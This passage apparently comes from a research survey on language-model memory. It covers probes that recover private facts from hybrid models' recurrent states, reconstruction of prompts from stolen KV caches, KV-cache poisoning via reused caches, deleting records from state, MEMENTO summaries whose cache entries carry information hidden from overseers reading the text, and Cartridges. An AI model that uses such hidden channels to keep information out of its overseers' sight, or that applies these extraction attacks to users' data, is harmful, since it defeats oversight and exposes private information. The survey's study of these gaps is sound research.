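The translated memory is the most obvious problem. The published needle scores for this test cover only the Kimi pair, and they come from an early version of the translator that found just 13% of the 40 needles, or about five, before anything was emptied. Kvedaras and Rasymas write that the Qwen pair also lost every needle, but they give no separate figures for it. That result would be much stronger evidence, because the Qwen pair's translator had been finding all of the needles.

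The last row of the table may matter just as much. In split-prefill, the model reads the question after the researchers have emptied the state, so the recurrent layers at least contain information about the question when the answer begins. In the translation study, the question seems to have been part of the translated text, so the recurrent layers would have started the answer with almost nothing. This fits the Qwen model's behavior in another test, where it responded to 237 of 300 questions by starting a new system prompt after its state was emptied. A model in that condition will fail a needle test even if its attention layers hold the code perfectly.

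Other results from the translation study suggest that attention does carry the access code. When Kvedaras and Rasymas gave Kimi-Linear its own original entries in a single attention layer and left the rest of the translated memory in place, recall rose from 13% to 100%. Giving it all 20 of its original recurrent states resulted in 3% recall. In a third pair of models, recall was 13% with a translator trained to work with an empty state, compared with 86% when the translator also supplied a state. An empty state therefore greatly reduces recall but does not always eliminate it.

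Both studies are therefore consistent with attention supplying the exact value while the recurrent state keeps the model on task. Nobody has yet shown whether attention can find a fact in a long text without a state from that text, because the long-text test used translated memories and the clean test used short contexts. Running split-prefill on Kimi-Linear's own memory at 32,000 tokens, once with the question before the cut and once with it after, would do much to answer this question.

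## Private facts recovered from a recurrent state

In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find out what the recurrent state contains in two small hybrid models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B and IBM's Granite-4.0-H-350M. Two months earlier, Afendulev and colleagues had tested what a hybrid model can do with its recurrent state, but they trained no probes. Fu, Liu and colleagues are concerned about privacy because an assistant that keeps a user's state between sessions keeps something derived from everything the user wrote, and someone might copy part of it while it is in storage or moving between machines.

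### Five items with four options each

Fu and colleagues wrote histories for synthetic people. Each history given to Qwen contained a private condition, a secret "vault word", some public details, and rules for how the assistant should answer the commands PING, STATUS and VERIFY. The condition, the word and each rule had four possible values. They saved the recurrent state after a short public exchange, before any question about the private facts or the rules.

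They then took 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers (0.174%), rounded each to 8 bits, and counted the ones, which gave an integer from 0 to 8. For each item they trained a linear probe on 384 people and tested it on 128 others, whose histories used different wording. They ran the whole experiment twice.

| Correctly identified | Condition | Vault word | PING | STATUS | VERIFY | Condition and word together |
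|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 83.6% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Second run | 89.1% | 33.6% | 47.7% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

The result for the condition is strong, given how little of the state the probe used, but the result for the vault word is much weaker. The probe only had to choose among four known words, and in the second run it was right for 43 of 128 people, when guessing would average 32. The last column is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe that identified the condition this well and guessed the word would already score 21–22%.

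A model can have information even when the probes score low. In a further experiment with 128 new people, the probes identified the STATUS rule for 47 and the VERIFY rule for 45, but the model followed the STATUS rule for 123 and the VERIFY rule for 124. It evidently stored the rules either in its KV cache or in the 99.8% of the state that the probes didn't use.

These probes also find only what someone has trained them to find. A probe for allergies needs labelled examples of patients with different allergies, and it won't reveal that a record also mentions a pregnancy. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't use this method to list what a state contains.

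The Granite experiment was simpler, with one private condition and one response rule. Probes using 0.149% of the state identified the condition in 68.8% of the test records in one run and 82.8% in the other, and identified the rule in every test record in both runs. This does not establish that Granite's state exposes rules more than Qwen's does, because the researchers saved Granite's state after the user had given the command, when the model may already have been preparing its answer. The people, the histories and the number of items also differed, and Fu and colleagues say that their figures do not rank the two models.

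Granite's results show that the location of the information varies. 32 well-chosen numbers identified the condition 75% of the time. In the first run, those numbers came from 14 layers, while most of the best numbers for the rule came from the last two recurrent layers. An auditor who samples only a few layers could find an instruction and miss a private fact.

### After the conversation moves on

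Fu and colleagues then continued the Qwen conversations on public topics and applied the original probes without retraining them. After 24 turns, the probes still identified the condition for 42.2% of people and a response rule for 45.3%. As controls, they ran the same public conversations with a different private condition and without the original rules, and scored the probes against the original answers. The probes then scored 21.1% and 25.8%, so the public text can't explain the result.

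The 21-point gap for the condition may be slightly too large. In a control, a probe that correctly identifies the replacement condition is marked wrong, which could push the control's accuracy below the guessing rate. The gap is 17 points when measured against guessing. However, a probe retrained after 24 turns might recover more, because later text changes the numbers in the state.

Twenty-four turns was also not very long, since the histories had fewer than 950 tokens. The experiment does not establish that the fact stayed in the state throughout, either. The attention layers could have read it from the KV cache during the public conversation and passed it to the recurrent layers above them, which would then have written it into their states again. Repeating the test with the fact's cache entries masked would help distinguish the two explanations.

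### A shift of 1.8 logits

To test whether the recurrent state affects what the model does, the researchers replaced one conversation's state with another's just before the user's last question. The two conversations had the same public text but different rules for VERIFY. The researchers left the KV cache unchanged.

They measured the effect in logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token and then exponentiates to get probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e$, or about 2.7.

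Swapping in the recurrent state from the other conversation moved the scores towards the answer required by that conversation's rule in all 384 pairs. The average shift was 1.81 logits, which multiplies the odds by about six. After 24 public turns, the shift was still 1.59 logits. Copying in a state from the same conversation changed nothing. Swapping only the last six recurrent layers shifted the scores by 1.76 logits, almost as much as the full swap.

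This is good causal evidence that the state influences the decision, but the decision may not have changed. A model that preferred its original answer by 5 logits would still prefer it by 3.2 and give the same reply. Fu and colleagues do not report how many replies changed. They also swapped a response rule in this experiment, not the private condition or the vault word. So the study finds that the state stores private facts and that the model uses a rule in the state, but it leaves open whether the model uses the private facts.

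### Age, which nobody had to mention

The last software experiment used SynthPAI, a public collection of 7,823 comments by 300 synthetic authors. Qwen read only the comments. A probe then used 8,192 numbers from Qwen's state to estimate the ages of authors not included in the probe's training data, with an average error of 6.6 years. Always guessing the median age of the training authors gave an average error of 11.3 years. The probe was closer than the median guess for 216 authors and further off for 84. Probes also beat simple baselines on sex, relationship status and education.

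An author's age can be recovered from the recurrent state even if the author never mentions it, because topics and style give clues. Language models can already estimate age from text, so it isn't surprising that a compressed version of the text preserves some of these clues. Removing explicit personal details from a prompt would therefore not be enough to keep them out of the state.

Fu and colleagues also report that private information can leak through the physical behaviour of the hardware, without anyone reading the state.

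These results all come from one preprint. The larger of the two probed models has two billion weights, while the largest Qwen3.5 has 397 billion. Every person in the study was synthetic, and real users' writing is less uniform than text made from templates, which would probably make the probes less accurate.

### Why a probe can succeed where the model fails

In the split-prefill experiments, Qwen3.5-4B retrieved no dictionary values from its recurrent state alone. This is consistent with a probe accuracy of 83.6%. The probe was trained on hundreds of labelled examples and chose among four options, whereas the model had to produce one exact word from its whole vocabulary and retrieve it from a larger set of entries. A vague trace of the topic "antibiotics" is enough for a probe to pick penicillin over latex, peanuts and bee stings, but not for a model to name the drug.

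The model also has to read the state through its own queries and later layers, and hybrids seem to learn to use the state to determine what to look up instead. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for one value. They ran a prompt asking about one key, took the last-token output of the three recurrent layers just before a particular attention layer, and inserted it into a prompt asking about another key. In 99% of cases the model answered the first prompt's question. Those recurrent layers determine which key to look up, and attention fetches its value from the cache. If the cache is empty, the model may have a good query but nothing to match it against.

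Information can also remain readable after the model can no longer use it. In a simplified version of the task in Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), *The Key Handoff*, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, so the model has to work out "Alice" before it can say where the ball is. The researchers copied the last token's vector from one story into another and checked whether the model looked up Alice's location in the second story. In three hybrid models, it no longer did so when the vector was copied after the last attention layer, although a probe could still read "Alice" from the vector.

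The division of roles between layers is only partial, however. Kale and colleagues also wrote a different fact into the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

In models without attention, poor storage can be a simpler cause of failed recall. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave two Mamba-2 models a name and then a phone book to find it in. The models could in principle have ignored every other entry, but they often failed. Adding a one-word flag to the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. In a version with professions instead of phone numbers, the flag also made the answer easier to recover from the state with probes. Without the flag, the models stored the entry poorly because the layers that write to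 the state did not yet have the information that it mattered.

When a model fails to report a fact, it may have stored the fact badly or it may be unable to retrieve what it stored. A probe can help distinguish the two, but only if it is run on the same model and the same facts, and nobody has yet done this with split-prefill and a state probe. The gap between 83.6% from a 2B model with four options and 0% from a 4B model with free answers is weak evidence of how much either state contains.

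### Rebuilding a prompt from a KV cache

A KV cache exposes far more than particular private facts. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed whole prompts from it, without training probes for particular facts. Each cache entry depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so an attacker with a copy of the model can try possible first tokens until one produces the first entry in the stolen cache, then move on to the second.

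Checking the tokens one by one takes at most a million trials for a text of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. Someone who has only the final recurrent state would have to test complete texts instead of single tokens, and there are $10^{50}$ possible texts.

Luo and colleagues reconstructed real chat prompts from the cache of a single layer in five models with one to eight billion weights. They scored each reconstruction by its overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest version of the attack, which the attacker first calibrates on known inputs, scored between 0.977 and 1. Without calibration, scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.84. The attacker needs the model's own weights or closely related ones. When Luo and colleagues used the original Llama-3.1-8B weights to attack a model trained further from it, the calibrated attack scored 0.87 on the first layer's cache but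 only 0.12 on a middle layer's. Their attack on LLaMA-2-7B using the weights of the older LLaMA-7B failed, scoring at most 0.05.

The attacked models were ordinary transformers, but Qwen3.5 also keeps a KV cache in a quarter of its layers, so it is presumably open to the same attack. If so, protecting the recurrent state would achieve little unless the cache is protected too.

Matching could also work on a recurrent state if the attacker knows almost all of the text. If they are missing only the condition, and it is one of four, they could compute the state for each possibility and see which matches the real one. This would probably work better than Fu and colleagues' probes, which had to work without the surrounding text.

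### Deleting a record from a mixed state

A recurrent state has no entries that belong to only one sentence, so an operator can't delete a sentence by dropping its entries. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026), which Fu and colleagues cite, tests several ways to delete a record from the memory of Kimi-Linear-48B. It counts a deletion as complete when the remaining memory matches what the model would have had if the record had never been in the text.

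One idea for removing a record from the state is to save the change it makes and subtract that change later. This works in a memory that only adds entries under fixed keys. In *Kathleen Remembers* (2026), subtracting one of five facts from such a memory reduced recall of that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, about the level of guessing, and left the other four intact.

It doesn't work with the delta rule. The update from the previous section has the form $S_t=S_{t-1}A_t+b_t$, where $A_t$ fades and erases old content and $b_t$ writes new content. Let $D_t$ be the difference between the state with the record and the state without it. Then

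$$D_t=D_{t-1}A_t+F_t$$

The first term is the record's original effect, altered by later erasures. An operator who has logged every $A_t$ can calculate this term. The second term, $F_t$, arises because the model processes later tokens differently when the record comes before them. For example, "she reacted badly last year" produces different keys and values after a sentence about penicillin.

In Ramesh's one-number example, the record raises the state from 1 to 2. The next token then adds 1 if the record came before it and 0 if not, so the state ends at 3 with the record and 1 without it. Subtracting the original difference of 1 from 3 gives 2 instead of 1. To calculate the missing correction, the operator has to process the later text again without the record, which already produces the correct state and makes the subtraction unnecessary.

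In tests on Kimi-Linear, the states with and without a record differed by a median of 30.8% immediately after the record and 4.5% after another 4,096 tokens, relative to the size of the state without the record. Subtracting the record's original effect, properly carried forward, left a difference of 4.4%. Subtracting the effect as first saved left 27.5%, much worse than the 4.5% that remained with no subtraction.

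Ramesh also compared how the model behaved after each kind of deletion, using 40 synthetic administrative records that each contained a distinctive code:

| Method | Model gives the exact code | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 40 of 40 | 1.000 |
| Telling the model to forget | 33 of 40 | 1.000 |
| Masking the record's attention entries | 0 of 40 | 0.740 |
| Masking and subtracting | 0 of 40 | 0.519 |
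| Restoring an earlier copy and reprocessing | 0 of 40 | 0.500 |

The detection score measures how well someone who suspects a particular code can tell from the model's probabilities whether it was in the text. Guessing scores 0.5. Masking would have passed an audit that only prompted the model for the code, but the attack still detected 12 of the 40 records, with false alarms in 3 of 40 contexts that never contained the record. Subtraction changes only the recurrent matrices, so the fall in the score from 0.740 to 0.519 suggests they held most of the remaining trace.

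Clearing the recurrent matrices alone is no better. In one example, Kimi-Linear still ranked the code first, with a probability of 0.88, because its attention entries were intact. This supports the view that attention can supply an exact value by itself, though one example isn't enough to settle the disagreement described in the previous section.

Restoring a copy of the state saved before the record and reprocessing the text after the record matched the standard exactly in all 80 contexts that Ramesh checked. A similar test on Qwen3.5-4B also succeeded. In a conversation with 128 records, deleting the oldest took 6.7 seconds of reprocessing, about as long as starting again. Saving a copy after every record took up 5.2 GiB. Keeping only every sixteenth copy reduced this to 0.36 GiB and raised the average reprocessing time from 3.5 to an estimated 3.9 seconds.

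Reprocessing uses the later messages unchanged, so if the assistant repeated a patient's diagnosis in one of its replies, that reply puts the diagnosis back into the state. The operator also has to find and remove such repetitions and every copy of the state saved after the original record.

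## MEMENTO: summaries whose cache entries hold more than their text

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, Microsoft Research, April 2026) trains models to summarise their own reasoning at intervals and to continue from the summaries, which saves memory. An overseer can read these summaries, whereas a KV cache or a recurrent state can't be read directly. But the summaries don't show everything the model still has to work with, because their cache entries also hold information that the words leave out.

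### One block, from 1,150 tokens to 194

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and the cache normally keeps entries for all of them. A MEMENTO model divides its working into blocks and, after each one, writes a short summary of what later steps are likely to need. Kontonis and colleagues call this summary a memento. Special markers show where blocks and summaries begin and end. As soon as the model writes the marker that closes a summary, the serving program deletes the block's entries from the cache. From then on, the model can attend only to the user's prompt, the summaries so far and the block it is writing. Ordinary eviction deletes entries without first summarizing them.

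The average block in the training data has about 1,150 tokens, and its summary has about 194. Qwen3-8B's cache uses 147,456 bytes per token, so the block takes up about 170 MB and the summary about 29 MB. Both are in the cache while the model writes the summary, and deleting the block afterward leaves only the summary's 29 MB.

Over a whole answer, the cache shrinks less than sixfold because the current block stays in it in full. With blocks and summaries of average length, a model that has just finished its ninth block holds eight summaries and one block, or 2,702 tokens, while an ordinary model would hold 10,350. Block lengths vary, and a single long block can raise the peak cache size considerably.

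In one published example, Qwen3-32B has to add up the 10th terms of all arithmetic sequences of integers that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. The summary of the first block contains the formula $4+(n-1)d$, the condition that the step $d$ divides both 20 and 30, and the candidate values 1, 2, 5 and 10. The last summary records that the model recomputed the 10th terms and confirmed a total of 178, but it doesn't list the terms, which are 13, 22, 49 and 94.

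### The training data and the two stages

Kontonis and colleagues started from 228,000 reasoning texts on mathematics, science and programming, written by an older Alibaba model. Even strong language models failed to divide a whole text into sensible blocks, so the researchers split the task in two. A version of GPT-5 rated each gap between sentences from 0 (in the middle of a thought) to 3 (a major change of direction). An ordinary program then chose the cuts that maximise

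$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b}s_b-0.5\,\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $K$ is the number of blocks, $s_b$ is the rating of each cut, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the block lengths. The second term penalises uneven blocks. For example, a 3,000-token text might have a gap rated 3 after token 300 and another rated 2.5 after token 1,400. Cutting at the first gap scores 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, and cutting at the second scores 1.25 − 0.03 = 1.22, so the program cuts at the second.

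GPT-5 also wrote the summaries and graded them out of 10. Only 28% of first drafts reached the pass mark of 8. Those that failed often left out a formula or a number. One draft summarized a calculation of basketball playoff odds and named the approach but not its equations. The grader gave it 5 and listed what was missing, and the revised version scored 8. With this feedback, 92% of summaries passed.

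Training had two stages, each with five passes over about 31,000 of the texts. In the first stage, the model learned the format while every token could still attend to all earlier ones. In the second, the researchers hid each completed block from all tokens after its summary, so the model had to learn to write summaries it could continue from. The summary's own tokens could still attend to the block, both in training and in use.

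### Accuracy, memory and speed

The main test was AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Kontonis and colleagues compared each MEMENTO model with the original model and with a control trained on the same texts without blocks or summaries.

| AIME 2026 | Original | Control | MEMENTO | Peak cache, original | Peak cache, MEMENTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 64.7% | 57.3% | 2.41 GB | 1.02 GB |
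| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 71.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% | 2.65 GB | 1.17 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.2% | 74.1% | 72.6% | 3.24 GB | 1.67 GB |

The peak cache was therefore about 2 to 2.5 times smaller. Averaged over five groups of tests in mathematics, science and programming, MEMENTO scored 6.3 points below the original model at 8B and 3.5 points below it at 32B. The controls also scored below the originals, so some of this loss comes from training on these texts. On average, MEMENTO scored 3.3 points below the control at 8B and 1.7 points below it at 32B.

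Kontonis and colleagues suggest that larger models cope better with compressed context, but their evidence comes from two models in one family, Qwen. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model less than half the size of the larger Qwen model, lost only 2.6 points on average compared with its original version.

The 8B model could still solve the problems. Taking the most common of three answers was enough to match the original's single-answer score. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of attempts that produce right answers, then raised its AIME 2026 score to 64.9% and cut the average gap to the original from 6.3 points to 1.8. The original did not get this extra training, so the comparison somewhat favors MEMENTO.

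The peak cache also grew, from 1.02 to 1.45 GB. Because the reward depended only on correct answers, the model started to write fewer, longer blocks, and the researchers had to cap blocks at 7,000 tokens. Training such a model for accuracy alone is likely to make it summarise less often.

With 240 requests running at once on one GPU, Qwen3-8B generated 4,290 tokens a second with MEMENTO and 2,447 without it, or 1.75 times as many. The whole batch finished 1.58 times as fast. But the effect on cache use depends on the problem and the model. On one AIME problem, the MEMENTO model wrote 31,000 tokens where the original needed 10,000, and its cache use, summed over the whole answer, was more than twice as high. Olmo-3-7B already limits 24 of its 32 layers to the latest 4,096 tokens, and MEMENTO reduced its peak cache on AIME 2026 by only 9% compared with the control.

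### Why the entries can hold more than the words

From the second layer up, the keys and values of a summary's tokens already reflect whatever attention read from the block, just as the entries for "said" and "she" held traces of "Ada" in the first section. The same word therefore gets different entries depending on what the model could attend to when it processed the word. Let $C(M\mid T)$ be the cache entries of summary $M$ computed with block $T$ in view, and $C(M)$ the entries for the same words without it. The hidden channel is the difference

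$$\Delta=C(M\mid T)-C(M)$$

and it stays in the cache when the serving program deletes the block's own entries.

In the arithmetic example, the model could still attend to its working on the four terms when it computed the cache entries for "178". A later token that attends to "178" may therefore receive some information about 13, 22, 49 and 94, although the summary doesn't mention them.

A summary's cache entries have room for far more information than its text contains. The words of a 194-token summary amount to about 3,300 bits at 17 bits per token, while its entries in Qwen3-8B take up 229 million bits. Spare capacity doesn't prove that the entries hold useful information beyond the text, so Kontonis and colleagues ran two experiments.

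### Recomputing the entries without the block

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote each summary as usual, with the block in view. The serving program then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone, and the model continued from there. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

The lower figure comes from eight attempts at each problem and the higher one from 64. Even so, the standard error for 240 attempts is about 3 points, so a 15-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger concern is that the model had trained only with entries computed while the block was in view, so switching to recomputed entries might by itself lower accuracy, even if $\Delta$ held nothing useful. Computing the summary's entries with an unrelated block in view would be a useful control. If accuracy stayed near 66%, the content of the block would not be what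 matters.

Kontonis and colleagues attribute the 15 points to the hidden channel. It seems safer to treat them as the drop caused by switching this particular model to restarts. Some earlier methods, such as InftyThink, train models from the outset to continue from text alone, and a model trained that way might lose less.

### Passcode digits in the summaries' entries

The second experiment tested what the entries contain. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of reasoning texts from AIME 2025, with 15,000 samples for each of two models. The text of the summaries was unrelated to the passcode. The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict each digit from a summary's keys and values in two layers. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data.

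| Digits identified correctly | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| First summary, written before the passcode appeared | 10% | 10% |
| Second summary, with the passcode's block in view | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third summary, after the block's deletion | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |

The first summary is a good control because it cannot contain a passcode that comes later in the text. The passcode must have reached the third summary in at least two steps, first from the block to tokens in the second summary, then from the second summary to later tokens. Each step needs its own layer, which fits the 8B model's results for the third summary, where the probe's accuracy was 10.8% at the fourth layer and 26.5% at the last.

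The leak is less useful to someone who needs the whole passcode than the single-digit scores suggest. If the errors on the five digits are independent, the probe would get all five right for 12–18% of passcodes from the second summary and about 0.1% from the third.

A toy model with four layers and 810,000 weights showed the same pattern on synthetic number sequences, and the digits were still detectable seven blocks later. As the model trained, its accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%, while the probe's accuracy on hidden blocks stayed at 17–19%. The leak therefore seems to be a by-product of how attention works, so a developer probably can't avoid it just by not training the model to leak.

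The probes show that the entries store information about the block, and the restart test suggests that the model uses such information. But the two experiments concern different information. The passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics, and the researchers neither asked the model to repeat it nor checked whether it affected an answer. We don't know what information the model uses from the entries when it solves a problem.

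### The same words with different entries

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) gives more direct evidence that later tokens' entries can carry a conclusion. In its experiments, the model read a context containing a field that determined a decision, and the researchers then changed the field. When they recomputed only the field's own entries, Llama-3.1-8B kept its old decision, scoring −0.028 on a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is the new one. When they also recomputed everything after the field, it scored 1.0. The model had evidently worked out the conclusion while reading and stored it in the entries of later tokens.

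The survey by Lin and colleagues reports that a reused cache and one recomputed from the same text can lead to different decisions. This finding comes from R²ECAP, an experiment in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) on three models with seven to nine billion weights. The difference depended on what the discarded context had contained, so a filter that checks only the retained text can miss a harmful influence. Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting all the text that contributed to a cache before storing it.

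The effect can also occur without an attacker. Search-based systems often process a document once and reuse its cache entries in many prompts. *SAFE-KV* (2026) points out that two caches with the same tokens at the same positions can give different answers if the model originally processed a document after different text. Its remedy is to choose a document in the prompt and recompute the entries from that document onwards.

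### What a readable summary tells an overseer

In the restart test, the 8B model still solved half of the AIME 2024 problems with only the prompt, the text of the summaries and its current block. This suggests that an overseer who reads the summaries sees much of what the model needs to continue. But if a summary doesn't mention a patient's diagnosis, that isn't evidence that the diagnosis is gone from the model's memory.

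Summaries can also mislead through their wording. The grader of MEMENTO's training data gave a point for leaving out wrong intermediate steps and deducted one for describing the process at the expense of the findings, although the summariser's instructions asked it to keep important rejected attempts. This grading suits a model that has to continue a calculation, but an overseer may be most interested in the approaches the model considered and dropped. And when the model "confirms" a total of 178 in a summary, the reader can't tell from that summary whether the check was sound.

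Lin and colleagues describe a related problem in assistants that keep written notes between sessions. In one study, the assistants sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. Editing the notes made the assistants rely on the claim less, so an overseer can at least correct memory that is readable.

MEMENTO also helps oversight because its blocks are text. Deleting a block's cache entries saves 170 MB, but its words take up only a few kilobytes, and an operator can easily keep them. Everything in the hidden channel comes from the prompt, the blocks and the summaries, so a complete log of these contains all the information that could have entered the channel. The log doesn't show which information the cache entries kept or whether the model used it. Methods that store summaries only as vectors, such as the Cartridges described in the next section, don't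 even leave a readable summary.

### The price of restarting from text

Restarting from the summaries removes the hidden channel, since $C(M)$ then depends only on the text that remains. This lowered the 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 15 points. It also takes some extra computation, since nine restarts with summaries of average length would reprocess 8,730 summary tokens in total, and the prompt nine times. Prefill is fast, so the loss of accuracy is probably the bigger drawback.

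A restart can't correct a summary's text. In a test with rules about zones and routes, *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) hid an outdated fact and recomputed all the later cache entries, but the old conclusion remained in the text of a note. If a summary contains a patient's name or a wrong result, the operator has to edit the summary before recomputing. In a hybrid model, the operator would also have to reset the recurrent state.

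Restarting seems worthwhile when memory passes from one user to another, or when someone has asked for information to be deleted. Within one calculation for one user, an operator can keep the hidden channel and log the blocks.

### Commercial context compaction

Companies that sell access to language models offer a similar service, usually called compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit in the model's context. Only some of these companies let customers read the result.

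OpenAI lets customers compact a conversation automatically once it passes a chosen length, on request, or through a separate service. In each case the customer gets back an encrypted item that OpenAI's guide calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The sample output in OpenAI's reference manual has the user's message in plain text beside an item that contains only encrypted content. According to earlier documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stayed word for word, while the encrypted item replaced the assistant's messages, tool results and reasoning. Customers can keep a transcript of the visible messages, but they can't check which parts of it the item preserves.

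It is unclear whether the item holds text or vectors. OpenAI's guide refers to a "summary" at one point, while the earlier documentation said the item preserves the model's "latent understanding". The item seems unlikely to be an ordinary KV cache, because even MEMENTO's 194-token summary takes up 29 MB in a small model, which is a lot to send back and forth with every request.

Anthropic's service writes summaries that customers can read. According to Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation from May 2026, Claude writes a summary when the conversation passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens. The customer returns the summary with the next request, and the service then drops all earlier messages. Customers can replace the instructions for writing the summary, or pause after it to add messages of their own. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also says that customers can request compaction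 or use their own summariser. Claude presumably continues from the words of the summary, as in a restart, although a server could in principle reuse the original cache entries.

Even then, customers who inspect a transcript can read the summary but can't compare it with all of the reasoning behind it, because Anthropic encrypts the blocks that contain Claude's thinking.

Developers of other tools have had to allow for both readable and unreadable results. The Agent Client Protocol's *session compaction* proposal, part of a standard for connecting AI agents to programs such as code editors, includes an optional field for a readable summary. Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), supports both the companies' own compaction and plain written summaries. Evaluators who choose written summaries can read what an agent carried forward, but may be testing a different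 configuration from the one customers use.

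## Cartridges: a document trained into a short cache

A Cartridge is a short KV cache that an operator trains for one document, so that a model can answer questions about the document without processing it. Cartridges can save a great deal of memory when many people ask about the same text. An overseer can at least read a MEMENTO summary, but a Cartridge contains no words, and nobody can match its entries to words in the document.

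### From gist tokens to Cartridges

In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained language models to condense a prompt into a few "gist" tokens. During training, later tokens could attend to the gist tokens but not to the prompt, so the model had to store whatever it would need from the prompt in the gist tokens' cache entries. An operator could then save and reuse these entries. The method compressed prompts by up to 26 times and reduced computation by up to 40%, but the models ran only 4.2% faster.

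Gist tokens require changes to the model's weights. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and trains keys and values directly. A Cartridge for a 100,000-token document might have 2,048 entries in each layer. In the eight-billion-weight model from the first section, these entries take up 268 MB, compared with 13.1 GB for the document's full cache.

The entries start as the keys and values of the document's first 2,048 tokens, and training then adjusts them. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about long fictional patient records, accuracy was 55.3% with this start and 29.9% when the entries started as random numbers.

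### Training on questions about the text

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a Cartridge to predict the text of a financial filing. It memorised the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model using it handled most other questions about the filing poorly.

They therefore have the model quiz itself, which they call self-study. A program shows the model a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens and a general instruction, such as to ask a question about it or request a summary. One copy of the model writes a message and another copy replies, both with the passage in view. Training then looks for the Cartridge $Z$ that minimises

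$$\sum_{(x,c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(\cdot\mid c,\,x_{<i})\;\Big\|\;p(\cdot\mid Z,\,x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a conversation about passage $c$, and $x_{<i}$ is the part of it before token $i$. The first probability comes from the model with the passage in its context, and the second from the same model with only the Cartridge. Suppose the next word is either "penicillin" or "latex". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the passage, and 0.5 each with the Cartridge, this token adds 0.37 to the total. Training the Cartridge to match all the probabilities scores 3.7 points higher on LongHealth than training it only on the words of the conversation.

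### Memory, speed and accuracy

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that, averaged over their tests, cartridges matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory and 26.4 times the peak throughput. The throughput figure applies to a server with many users who each have a different document. The memory savings varied widely between tests, reaching 10 times on LongHealth and 100 times on questions about research papers. The 100-fold figure is weaker evidence, because that test measured the probability the model assigned to the reference answers and didn't check the answers it would write.

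Cartridges also work for texts that don't fit in a model's context, since self-study only needs one passage at a time. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers. Llama-8B's translations scored 11.0 points higher with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context, on a measure of overlap with reference translations.

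In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) of Amazon trained one Cartridge per document for Qwen3-8B and varied the compression. Questions in the FinQA benchmark require calculations from the tables and text of company reports.

| Compression | LongHealth | FinQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (full document) | 87.4% | 66.8% |
| 2-fold | 81.1% | 62.7% |
| 10-fold | 80.1% | 50.7% |
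| 20-fold | 78.9% | 45.0% |
| 100-fold | 77.3% | 23.0% |
| No document | 37.5% | 2.9% |

The questions about patient records are multiple-choice with five options, so a rough memory of the record may be enough to answer them. FinQA requires exact figures, and most of the accuracy on it is lost at 100-fold compression. An operator who tests a Cartridge only with multiple-choice questions will probably overestimate how well it preserves numbers.

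Cartridges can also interfere with one another. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained Cartridges and got sensible answers to questions that needed both documents. But when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 together, accuracy on LongHealth fell from 73.6% to 26.0%, lower than with no document. The number of Cartridges may explain the difference. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, also found that accuracy falls as more memories are combined. When Hardalov and colleagues trained the Cartridges with others present as distractors, accuracy with all 20 loaded was 77.8%.

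### When the training pays for itself

Training a good Cartridge for Llama-8B takes Eyuboglu and colleagues about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 14,400 GPU-seconds. The number of queries needed to recover this is

$$N=\frac{\text{training cost}}{\text{cost per query with the full text}-\text{cost per query with the Cartridge}}$$

One H100 takes roughly 10 seconds to process a 100,000-token document, assuming it reaches 40% of its peak speed. To generate a 500-token answer, the GPU then reads the document's 13.1 GB cache once per token, which takes 2.2 seconds in total at 3 terabytes a second. With a 268 MB Cartridge, those reads take 0.04 seconds.

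| What the operator would otherwise do | GPU time saved per query | Queries to break even | At 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
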